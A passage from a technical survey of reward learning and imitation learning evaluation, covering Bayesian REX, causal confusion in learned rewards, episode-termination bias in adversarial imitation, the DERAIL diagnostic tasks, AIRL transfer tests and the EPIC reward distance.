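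To test whether D-REX merely rewards survival, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on a reward of +1 per step. D-REX did better in every game except Pong, which shows that its reward captures more than survival, although it could still include a survival bonus.

A third method, Bayesian REX, revealed such a reward. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to infer a probability distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's method also does this, but it has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward, which on Atari would take over ten hours of training each. Bayesian REX first learns 64 features of the screen and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them, so it can score each candidate with the ranking probability above, using feature totals computed once. It draws 100,000 candidates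 in about five minutes on a laptop. With the same 12 demonstrations per game, it beat T-REX in three of five games.

Brown and colleagues then used the distribution to predict the returns of other policies. They included one that does nothing, because they suspected that the learned rewards gave a little reward for every step. This policy survived until the emulator timed out in Beam Rider and never released the ball in Breakout.

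| Game | Policy | Steps | True score | Predicted return (mean) | Predicted return (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Weakest PPO checkpoint | 1,373 | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | Best PPO checkpoint | 2,965 | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Best PPO checkpoint | 1,021 | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the most probable reward | 8,780 | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
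| Breakout | Does nothing | 7,000 | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In both games, a policy that did nothing had a higher predicted return than the best checkpoint. In Beam Rider, its predicted reward per step was about a nineteenth of the checkpoint's, but its episodes lasted 34 times as long.

A plot of learned against true return would not have shown this. Across the four Beam Rider checkpoints that Brown and colleagues tested, the true score has a correlation of 0.998 with predicted return and 0.997 with the number of steps, so a step counter would have looked just as good. The D-REX plots have the same weakness, because their held-out games also came from PPO agents trained on the true score.

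Brown and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile of the predicted return as a warning sign. In Beam Rider, it clearly flags the policy that does nothing. In Breakout, it flags the policy that scored 401 far more strongly, probably because no demonstration had come close to that level of play. Adding one ranked game from each of these two policies corrected the predictions, with a mean of 607 for the good policy and −5 for the idle one, but the ranking required knowing which policy was better.

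The best evidence that the learned reward depends on more than how long a game lasts comes from games of equal length. A person played Beam Rider in four ways, for 1,000 steps each: well, badly, pretending to play while avoiding hits on enemies, and flying into enemy fire without shooting. The true scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0. The predicted returns were in the same order, at 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, but the game that scored nothing still had more than half the predicted return of the good one.

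### Accurate rankings, wrong rewards

Elapsed time is one example of a wider problem, in which a learned reward ranks unseen demonstrations correctly by relying on something that merely accompanies success. Tien, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Their main tasks were Reacher and two simulated care tasks, in which a robot arm feeds a patient or scratches an itch, and they did not use Atari. As in D-REX, they made demonstrations of varying quality by adding noise to an expert's actions, but they used the true reward to label which demonstration in each pair was better.

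Rewards learned from 52,326 labelled pairs ordered 93% to 98% of new pairs correctly. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded 10% of the time on Reacher, 60% on feeding and 1% on scratching, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for agents trained on the true reward. The learned rewards gave higher returns to the failing agents than to the successful ones, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures.

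For example, nearly all the demonstrations for the feeding robot approach the patient's mouth from the front. In front of the mouth, the distance to it and the signed difference in position rank states the same way, and the network learned the signed difference. Behind the head, the distance grows again while the signed difference keeps improving, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

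On Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun, because high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the result. On Atari, the input is the whole screen, and researchers have to find the misleading parts. For T-REX, Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of lives in every game, as well as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and half the dashboard in Enduro.

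*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) separates reward confusion from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward during training is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. When the coin in the game CoinRun is always on the right, for example, agents can learn to run right instead of collecting it. Either problem could produce a low score in a transfer test, so training a second agent on the true reward helps to tell them apart.

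These criticisms were still current in 2026, when *Imitating the Imperfect* questioned D-REX's assumption that more noise always makes play worse, an assumption that may not hold in more complex tasks. It also objected that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before RL begins, so the agent can reach states that the demonstrations never covered, as happened with the frozen rewards in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. Its method infers each demonstrator's skill from a mixed dataset instead of requiring a ranking.

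Tien and colleagues found one partial exception, HalfCheetah. With 7,140 or more labelled pairs, the learned reward gave the agent trained on the true reward about the same score as the agent trained on the learned reward, or a higher one. They attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. This simplicity probably also helped T-REX learn from HalfCheetah's worst checkpoints, since a reward that rises with speed among slow gaits also rises at faster ones.

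## From 2018: episode endings, constant rewards and diagnostic environments

HalfCheetah also differs from Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid in that a fall does not end the episode. The other three tasks end episodes according to hand-chosen rules, and an IRL algorithm's episodes follow these rules even though it never receives the reward function.

### How an ending gives away the task

Ending an episode is equivalent to giving zero reward at every later step. A constant positive reward therefore favours long episodes, as in the corridor where pressing left ended the episode, and a constant negative reward favours short ones.

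Suppose a Hopper earns a constant 0.69 per step and the episode ends when it falls. Ignoring discounting, a robot that falls after 20 steps collects about 14, and one that balances for 1,000 steps collects about 690. With a constant −0.69, the totals are about −14 and −690, so the best policy is to fall immediately. Neither reward contains information about hopping, but with the positive one the robot learns not to fall, which is a large part of the task.

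In adversarial imitation learning, the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward often determines the reward's sign before training begins. Many papers after GAIL reverse its convention, so that the classifier's output D is near 1 for expert-like behaviour. The table shows three common formulas, including −log(1 − D), which is GAIL's reward under the reversed convention.

| Classifier output D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
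|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (resembles the learner) | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 (cannot tell) | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 (resembles the expert) | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give a higher reward to a step that more closely resembles the expert's. However, −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while log D is always negative, so it encourages the agent to end it.

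### A third of the expert's score without demonstrations

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested how well an agent can do from the sign of the reward alone. They left GAIL's classifier untrained, so it output 0.5 for every state-action pair, and trained an agent on −log(1 − D). Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, which was roughly a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning. A Hopper that stands still gets about the same return, so the agent had probably learned to balance and little else.

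The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a process with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal.

A classifier trained on these two runs gives D = 1/2 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal, and 0 for moving back. The rewards under −log(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's run earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78. The detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 ≈ 2.44, so the learner prefers it. The expert's run would earn more only with a discount factor below about 0.73, far below the values researchers normally use.

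Kostrikov and colleagues saw this failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. GAIL with the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality.

AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it is also biased early in training. The classifier can easily tell an untrained learner from an expert, so most of the learner's steps earn a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that agents then often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

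### A learned reward for the end state

Discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) addresses this by learning a reward for what happens after the episode ends. When an episode ends in a terminal state, DAC adds an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. In the data, this state is a row of zeros plus an indicator set to 1. The classifier trains on this state like any other, so it can learn whether the expert's episodes end this way.

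With discount factor γ, an absorbing state with reward r_a per step adds γ·r_a/(1 − γ) to the return of the last real step. If the untrained classifier gives a reward of 0.69 everywhere and γ is 0.99, falling over adds 0.99 × 0.69/0.01 ≈ 68. Staying upright forever adds the same amount, so the constant reward no longer favours survival. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, so training the classifier lowers the reward for falling.

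DAC learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the robot arm. It also reuses past experience, which cut the interaction it needed with the environment by a factor of ten on average.

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same fault in IQ-Learn, a 2021 method that learns the values of actions directly and leaves the reward implicit. Under one setting of the objective that Al-Hafez and colleagues analyse, the target reward is +1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's. With γ = 0.99, a learner that continues forever has a value of −1/0.01 = −100. IQ-Learn assumes a value of zero after an episode ends, so a fall has a value of only −1 and looks far better than continuing. LS-IQ gives the learner's absorbing state a value of −100, so a fall also has a value of −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100.

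Al-Hafez and colleagues tested the change on a toy task where a point must reach a central area and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden zone. The point reached the area consistently with their rule but not with IQ-Learn's. They suspect that the same bias explains one IQ-Learn variant's poor results on Hopper, Walker2d and a simulated Atlas robot, all of which are more likely to fall than Ant or HalfCheetah.

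### Tasks that can end in more than one way

DAC's absorbing state is identical for every kind of ending. If the expert always ends the episode by reaching the goal, the classifier may also reward the learner for ending it some other way. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, raised this objection and tested it on five small gridworlds:

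- **Empty:** the agent walks to a goal square.
- **DoorKey:** the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal.
- **GoToDoor:** there are four coloured doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- **RedBlueDoors:** the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue one ends the episode in any case.
- **DistShift:** the agent must reach the goal, and stepping into lava also ends the episode.

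They trained each method on 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. They also ran the two rewards that never change sign with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, as Kostrikov and colleagues had done on Hopper. The table gives the share of episodes that succeeded, out of a total of 60 from three training runs.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
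| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant −log 0.5 = +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant log 0.5 = −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

An agent trained with a constant negative reward solved Empty every time and DistShift in 65% of episodes. A perfect score on Empty therefore doesn't show that a method learned anything from the demonstrations. RedBlueDoors is a much better test, because an agent that only tries to end the episode quickly opens the blue door first and fails. The constant reward scored 0 there. On GoToDoor, an agent that opens the nearest door should find the red one about a quarter of the time, so DAC's score of 0.26 is no better than opening the nearest door.

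Jena and colleagues call log D − log(1 − D) a neutral reward and argue for it with a simple example. Suppose a perfect classifier gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. If the discount factor γ is above 0.618, an agent that alternates forever between expert and other actions gets a higher return than one that finishes the task. If other actions instead get −R, the penalties offset the rewards, and finishing the task is better for every γ.

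This argument assumes a perfect classifier, so it does not address the early phase of training that worried Kostrikov and colleagues. All five tasks reward finishing, so the experiment does not test whether a neutral reward works on a robot that must stay upright. The comparison with DAC is also limited, because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version, which does not reuse past experience.

### What standing still is worth

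Episode endings affect what a method learns, and its score also depends on the alive bonus. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists the total bonus over a full episode as 1,000 on Hopper and Walker2d and 5,000 on Humanoid. The table compares these totals with the experts' scores in two papers.

| Robot | Return for standing still | Expert in LS-IQ | Share of LS-IQ's expert | Share of Ho and Ermon's expert |
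|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,300 | 30% | 28% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 5,842 | 17% | 15% |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 6,233 | 80% | 52% |

A motionless robot on Humanoid gets 52% or 80% of the expert's return, depending on how well the researchers trained their expert. A method that reaches 80% may therefore have learned nothing about walking, and percentages from different papers are not comparable.

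These shares are approximate because Al-Hafez and colleagues used version 3 of the Gym tasks, while Ho and Ermon's 2016 results may come from a different version. Users can also change the height range in which a robot counts as upright, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

Some researchers have changed the reward instead. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) replaces Hopper's alive bonus with a penalty of 3(z − 1.3)², where z is the height of the robot's centre of mass. A Hopper that stands still at z = 1.3 earns 0 per step, and one that lies on the ground at z = 0.3 loses 3. With this reward, the robot has to move forward to earn a positive return.

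### DERAIL: one fault per task

On a robot such as Hopper, a low score could come from a biased reward, a weak RL algorithm, too few demonstrations or a bug. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of small environments built to separate these causes. Freire and colleagues compare the tasks to unit tests in software, which are less realistic than a test of the whole program but faster, more reliable and better at locating a fault. Each task should test one thing and be as simple as possible, and the suite should cover many abilities.

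Two of the tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for termination bias. They have the same three states, two actions and a limit of ten steps:

1. From state 0, both actions lead to state 1.
2. From state 1, one action leads back to state 0, and the other leads to state 2.
3. State 2 ends the episode.

The reward is +1 in every state of EarlyTerm+ and −1 in every state of EarlyTerm−. In EarlyTerm+, the best policy moves between states 0 and 1 for all ten steps and earns 10. In EarlyTerm−, the best policy goes straight to state 2 and earns −2. A random policy lasts 3.875 steps on average, so it earns an average of 3.875 in EarlyTerm+ and −3.875 in EarlyTerm−.

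An algorithm that always prolongs the episode gets a normalised score of 1 on EarlyTerm+ and (−10 + 3.875)/(−2 + 3.875) ≈ −3.3 on EarlyTerm−. One that always ends it early gets −0.3 on EarlyTerm+ and 1 on EarlyTerm−. The true reward is a constant, so the learner only has to work out its sign, but no algorithm with a fixed preference for long or short episodes can pass both tasks.

Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL on both environments. The versions from the *imitation* and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version published with AIRL's code did the opposite. A GAIL baseline on Hopper could therefore be strong or weak depending on the implementation.

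The demonstration-based algorithms had 500,000 steps of optimal demonstrations, and each run was repeated with 15 random seeds, so a shortage of data does not explain the failures. The algorithms' settings were not tuned, however, and tuning might improve some of the weaker results.

| Task | What it tests | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyTerm+ | Bias towards ending the episode | GAIL from *imitation* and Stable Baselines | GAIL from AIRL's code |
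| EarlyTerm− | Bias towards prolonging the episode | GAIL from AIRL's code | GAIL from *imitation* and Stable Baselines |
| RiskyPath | Chance in the dynamics | Maximum causal entropy IRL | MaxEnt |
| Branching | Finding a single correct path of ten choices | Most methods that learn from demonstrations | Learning from preferences |
| InitShift | A learner that starts somewhere new | Learning from preferences | Methods that learn from demonstrations |
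| LargestSum | Observations with 50 numbers | Behavioural cloning | Most other methods |

RiskyPath exposes MaxEnt's assumption that an agent can control the outcomes of chance events. The agent can take a safe route to the goal in two steps or gamble on a shortcut, which leads with equal probability to the goal or to a state with a reward of −100. A successful gamble reaches the goal one step sooner and collects one more reward of +1, so MaxEnt's exponential model makes it e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the safe route. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later version that accounts for chance, did well on this task.

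InitShift detects the same error as in the five-cell corridor's reward of "+1 for every press of the right button". The expert chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice, and earns the most, +2, by choosing action 1 both times. The learner starts in the state reached by choosing action 0 first, where action 0 earns +1 and action 1 earns −1. Methods that learned a reward for state-action pairs did worse than random, because they had learned that action 1 is good. Methods whose reward depended only on the state did about as well as random, because the demonstrations don't cover this part of the decision tree. Preference learning succeeded because it uses choices between pairs of the learner's own runs, which do cover it.

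On the EarlyTerm tasks, however, some preference learning runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. The implementation compared clips of equal length, which all earn the same reward in these tasks. The reward network therefore kept its random starting values, which by chance favoured staying in some runs and leaving in others.

### Robots whose episodes never end early

DERAIL can detect termination bias in an algorithm, but it cannot fix a benchmark that rewards that bias. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, notes that in mountain car and the pole-balancing task CartPole an algorithm needs to learn only one bit of information, the sign of the reward. It also argues that DAC's absorbing states only let every algorithm exploit the endings equally well, which does not solve the problem.

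The library's developers recommend fixed-horizon environments, where every episode has the same length. By default, the software raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference learning on episodes of varying length. Ibarz and colleagues had taken a similar precaution when they hid the ends of games from their Atari agents.

A companion package, seals, provides fixed-horizon versions of the MuJoCo robots along with the DERAIL tasks. Its Hopper, Ant and Walker2d keep going after a fall, so a robot that falls has to get up or spend the rest of the episode on the ground. The observations also include the robot's position, because a learner should be able to see everything that the true reward depends on. (The standard HalfCheetah leaves out the first position coordinate, according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*.)

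Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested the algorithms in the *IMITATION* library on these versions. The scores below are calculated from the algorithms' average returns over five runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

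GAIL still matched the expert on Hopper and Walker2d, so it does not need episode endings to succeed there. Its untrained version had reached a third of the expert's return on the standard Hopper, but the rest of GAIL's score came from the demonstrations. AIRL failed on Ant and Walker2d. The library's paper notes that AIRL's original tests used a custom Ant and did not include Walker2d, so the failures may be limits of the method that were not visible in earlier tests.

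Behavioural cloning scored between 0.84 and 0.99, so these tasks leave little room to show that learning a reward is better than copying the demonstrations. A fixed horizon also does not change the scoring formula, so if the formula includes an alive bonus for upright steps, a robot that stands still continues to receive it.

### The case for ending episodes early

Ending an episode when the robot falls is more realistic than continuing, since a real robot may break and a real task often ends in failure at that point. It also leaves the best policy under the true reward unchanged, provided that policy never falls. Sun and colleagues call such a termination condition a loose constraint. Problems arise in IRL because a learned reward may have the wrong sign for the remaining steps.

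Ending episodes early also makes ordinary RL much easier. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, explains that the early training data would otherwise consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground. Sun and colleagues measured the effect by removing the alive bonus during training and running two RL algorithms on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid. Both algorithms learned to move when a fall ended the episode but failed when it did not.

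For IRL, harder training raises the risk of false negatives. It may have weakened the experts in the *IMITATION* paper, whose average returns were 2,631 on the fixed-horizon Hopper and 2,673 on the fixed-horizon Walker2d, compared with 3,300 and 5,842 for LS-IQ's experts on the standard versions. The two papers' training procedures may also differ, so the difference in episode endings may explain only part of the gap.

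The library's documentation allows variable-length episodes when the ending is trivial and the task is hard, as when a robot must stay upright and solve a Rubik's cube. The robot learns very little about solving the cube from knowing that it should not fall. The documentation still calls for researchers to disclose the endings prominently.

Researchers still end episodes early when the goal is to copy a movement. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to follow recorded motion, ends an episode when the body's position, orientation or joint angles stray too far from the recording. Unlike Hopper's endings, these come from the demonstration, so they give the learner no information about a hidden reward. Researchers who keep Hopper's endings can measure their effect with one extra training run on a constant reward.

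## From 2018: changed dynamics, new layouts and direct comparison of rewards

Even when a method's score does not depend on how episodes end, the reward it learns may work only in the environment where the expert acted. Levine and colleagues had tested for this on new random Objectworlds, but in the 2016 MuJoCo protocol every policy ran on the expert's own robot. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) reintroduced transfer tests. Its method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), aims to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change.

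### Separating the goal from the route

AIRL applies the classifier of Finn, Christiano and colleagues to single steps instead of whole trajectories. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a classifier of whole trajectories overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal. The single-step classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

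where π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the learned function. When the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 for every step, so f(s, a) must equal the log-probability of the expert's action. Under the maximum-entropy model this is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action, which measures how much better or worse it is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state.

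The advantage is a valid reward in the original environment, but it depends on where each action led there. Suppose an agent can press a red button, which leads to a room that gives a reward of +1 per step, or a blue one, which leads to an empty room, and it stays in whichever room it enters. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring noise in the expert's choices, pressing red has a value of 9 and pressing blue a value of 0. The advantages are 0 for red, −9 for blue and 0 for every action inside the rooms. If the buttons swap destinations, an agent trained on these advantages still presses red and ends up in the empty room.

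AIRL avoids this by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward is g, which depends only on the state in the version for transfer. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can represent whatever depends on the dynamics. In the two-button example, g is exactly 1 higher per step in the paying room than in the empty one, and h accounts for the −9. The user keeps g and discards h, and an agent trained on g presses blue after the wires change.

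Fu and colleagues prove that, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the best g equals the true reward plus a constant. The proof also requires that chains of links connect all the states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

A ring of four cells, where the agent has to move left or right at every step, fails this condition. Cells 1 and 3 are linked, and so are cells 2 and 4, but the two pairs are not linked to each other. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add 0.9 to the reward of the odd cells and subtract 1 from the even ones without changing any decision, because every path alternates between them and the additions cancel. If a new environment let the agent stand still, an agent trained on the learned reward would settle on an odd cell even if the true reward were +1 on cell 2.

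Restricting the reward to states also lowers performance when the true reward depends on actions, as it does on the Gym robots with their control cost. In an ordinary imitation test on HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward for state-action pairs and 892 with a state-only reward. The expert scored 1,811.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random worlds with 16 states, four actions and a reward only in state 0. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. After they drew new random dynamics, an agent planning with this reward did as well as one planning with the true reward. The state-action version had learned the advantage function, and an agent planning with it did only slightly better than a random policy.

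Both of the larger transfer tests use MuJoCo. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side in the test. In the other, a four-legged ant learns to run forwards and is then tested with its two front legs disabled and shrunk. In both, the researchers freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it in the changed environment.

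State-only AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal in the maze. The state-action rewards encouraged the agent to take the old route, which the wall now blocked. On the ant, state-only AIRL scored 130, and the ant turned round to crawl on its hind legs. GAIL's policy scored −59 when moved to the new ant without retraining. GAN-GCL, a version of the older whole-trajectory classifier, scored about −44.

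These comparisons favour AIRL to different degrees. GAIL's policy was not retrained on the new ant, while AIRL's agent was trained on it, so the gap between them partly reflects the value of retraining. GAN-GCL had already failed on HalfCheetah without any transfer, scoring −671, so its poor transfer scores are weak evidence about state-only rewards. The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in the reward network's inputs. A new policy trained on the true reward scored 316 with the disabled ant, and AIRL reached 41% of that.

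Moving the wall shows whether the learned reward depends on a particular route, and disabling legs shows whether it depends on a particular gait. Neither tests the reward in places the agent has no reason to visit before or after the change. The goal is in the same place in both mazes, so a reward for reaching those coordinates would do as well as a reward for reaching the target. In the five-cell corridor, a reward for pressing right passes a transfer test that moves the starting cell and fails only when the marker moves.

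### EPIC: comparing rewards without training a policy

When the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because rewards that lead to the same optimal policies can have very different values. Gleave and colleagues developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to solve this problem.

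The first step removes shaping by putting each reward R into a canonical form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average for leaving s′, and subtracts a constant that centres the result. A potential changes these averages by exactly the amount needed to cancel its effect on R.

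The second step samples transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms on them. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the distance doesn't depend on scale either.

An example with two rooms, X and Y, shows this. The agent can stay or switch rooms at each step, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in Y. The shaped version uses a potential of 1 in Y and 0 in X, with γ = 0.9. A third reward gives 1 for staying in the same room.

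| Step | True reward | Shaped version | Canonical form of both | Reward for staying | Its canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The distance between the true and shaped rewards is 0. The reward for staying has a correlation of 0 with both, so its distance from each is 0.71. An agent that starts in Y behaves identically under all three rewards, so we could not distinguish them by its score.

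Gleave and colleagues tested the EPIC distance on hand-written rewards in a 3 by 3 gridworld, for a point moving along a line, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the gridworld, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy when moves always succeed. When the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid a penalty of −4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27, computed without simulating any slipping.

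They also tested a distance measure based on the correlation between learned and true returns, which Ibarz and colleagues and Brown and colleagues had shown in scatter plots for Atari. In the moving-point environment, this measure gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, because shaping adds a different amount to the return for each random starting position. EPIC gave the same two rewards a distance of less than 0.001.

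### Good policies with bad rewards

Gleave and colleagues used Fu and colleagues' maze to test rewards learned in four ways, always with data generated from the true reward. They trained new policies on each learned reward in both versions of the maze. The EPIC distances in the table come from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, and the returns are averages over nine runs.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
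|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward values | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences between trajectories | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies performed as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so both versions would have scored almost perfectly under the GAIL protocol. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed, even in the maze where AIRL had learned them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable only for the steps that AIRL's own policy takes, and a new policy takes different steps at first. The same failure occurred in the pouring task of guided cost learning.

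The result also conflicts with Fu and colleagues' report that state-only AIRL consistently solved the moved-wall maze. Gleave and colleagues found AIRL slower and less stable in training than the other methods, so implementation or tuning may explain the difference. One successful transfer result for an adversarial method is weak evidence that another team would reproduce it.

A direct comparison such as EPIC covers only the transitions in its sample, just as a rollout covers only the states the policy visits, so it can miss differences elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. EPIC gave it a distance of only 0.017 on random behaviour and nearly 0 on expert behaviour, since neither often visits the distant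 state. On the mixture, the distance rose to 0.40.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits the value lost by acting on the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, grows as the sample covers the steps taken by the optimal policies less well. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a reward that is always +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 200, but even with perfect coverage the bound is below 200 only for distances under 0.125.

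### Corrections to EPIC

The canonical form draws the next state independently of the current one, so EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps that no agent can make, such as jumping through the wall of the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the learned reward is inaccurate on such steps because it was never trained on them. When the reward is a neural network, the EPIC distance may then mostly reflect errors that could never affect behaviour.

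*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound. Roughly, a distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

The guarantee can fail even in a small example. Suppose a world has two states, every action leads to either state with equal probability, and the agent has a red and a blue button. One reward gives +1 for red and −1 for blue, and another gives the reverse, so their EPIC distance is 1. Suppose we then add the same term to both rewards, +10 for landing in the first state and −10 for landing in the second. The agent cannot influence where it lands, so the term changes no decision, and the best button under one reward is still the worst under the other. But the added term dominates the correlation between the rewards, which rises from −1 to 0.98, and the distance falls to 0.10.

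Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds here because it grows with the size of the reward, but it is far too loose to be a useful warning. EPIC deliberately ignores the dynamics because a learned reward may be used under new ones. If the buttons did determine where the agent landed, the best policy under both rewards would be to go to the first state, and the small distance would be right. A designer therefore has to decide whether the distance should describe one known environment or all possible ones.

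*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC to handle samples that contain few of the possible transitions.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

All these tests check for errors after learning. Another option is to prevent them by recording the expert in several environments. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024), the learner chooses those environments one at a time.

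The learner keeps a set of candidate rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. For each available environment, it finds the policy that does best on average across the candidates and measures how much value that policy loses compared with the optimal policy for each candidate. It then asks the expert to act in the environment with the largest average loss. An environment that no policy can solve has a loss near zero, because all policies do equally badly there, so the learner avoids it.

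The first test is a grid maze with three goal squares worth +1 and lava squares worth −1. The learner can add, move or remove obstacles, and sees two demonstrations per maze. After three mazes, the learner had found all three goals and every strip of lava. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go anywhere else. Placing obstacles at random was not much better. Some random mazes walled the expert in, and in a second layout, even eight random mazes did not reveal all three goals.

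For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended AIRL so that all environments share one state-only reward g, while each has its own shaping function h. They built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by adding walls to a continuous maze or changing gravity and body measurements on three MuJoCo robots. Every method received 50 demonstrations in total. The table gives average normalised scores on the test environments, with the expert at 100.

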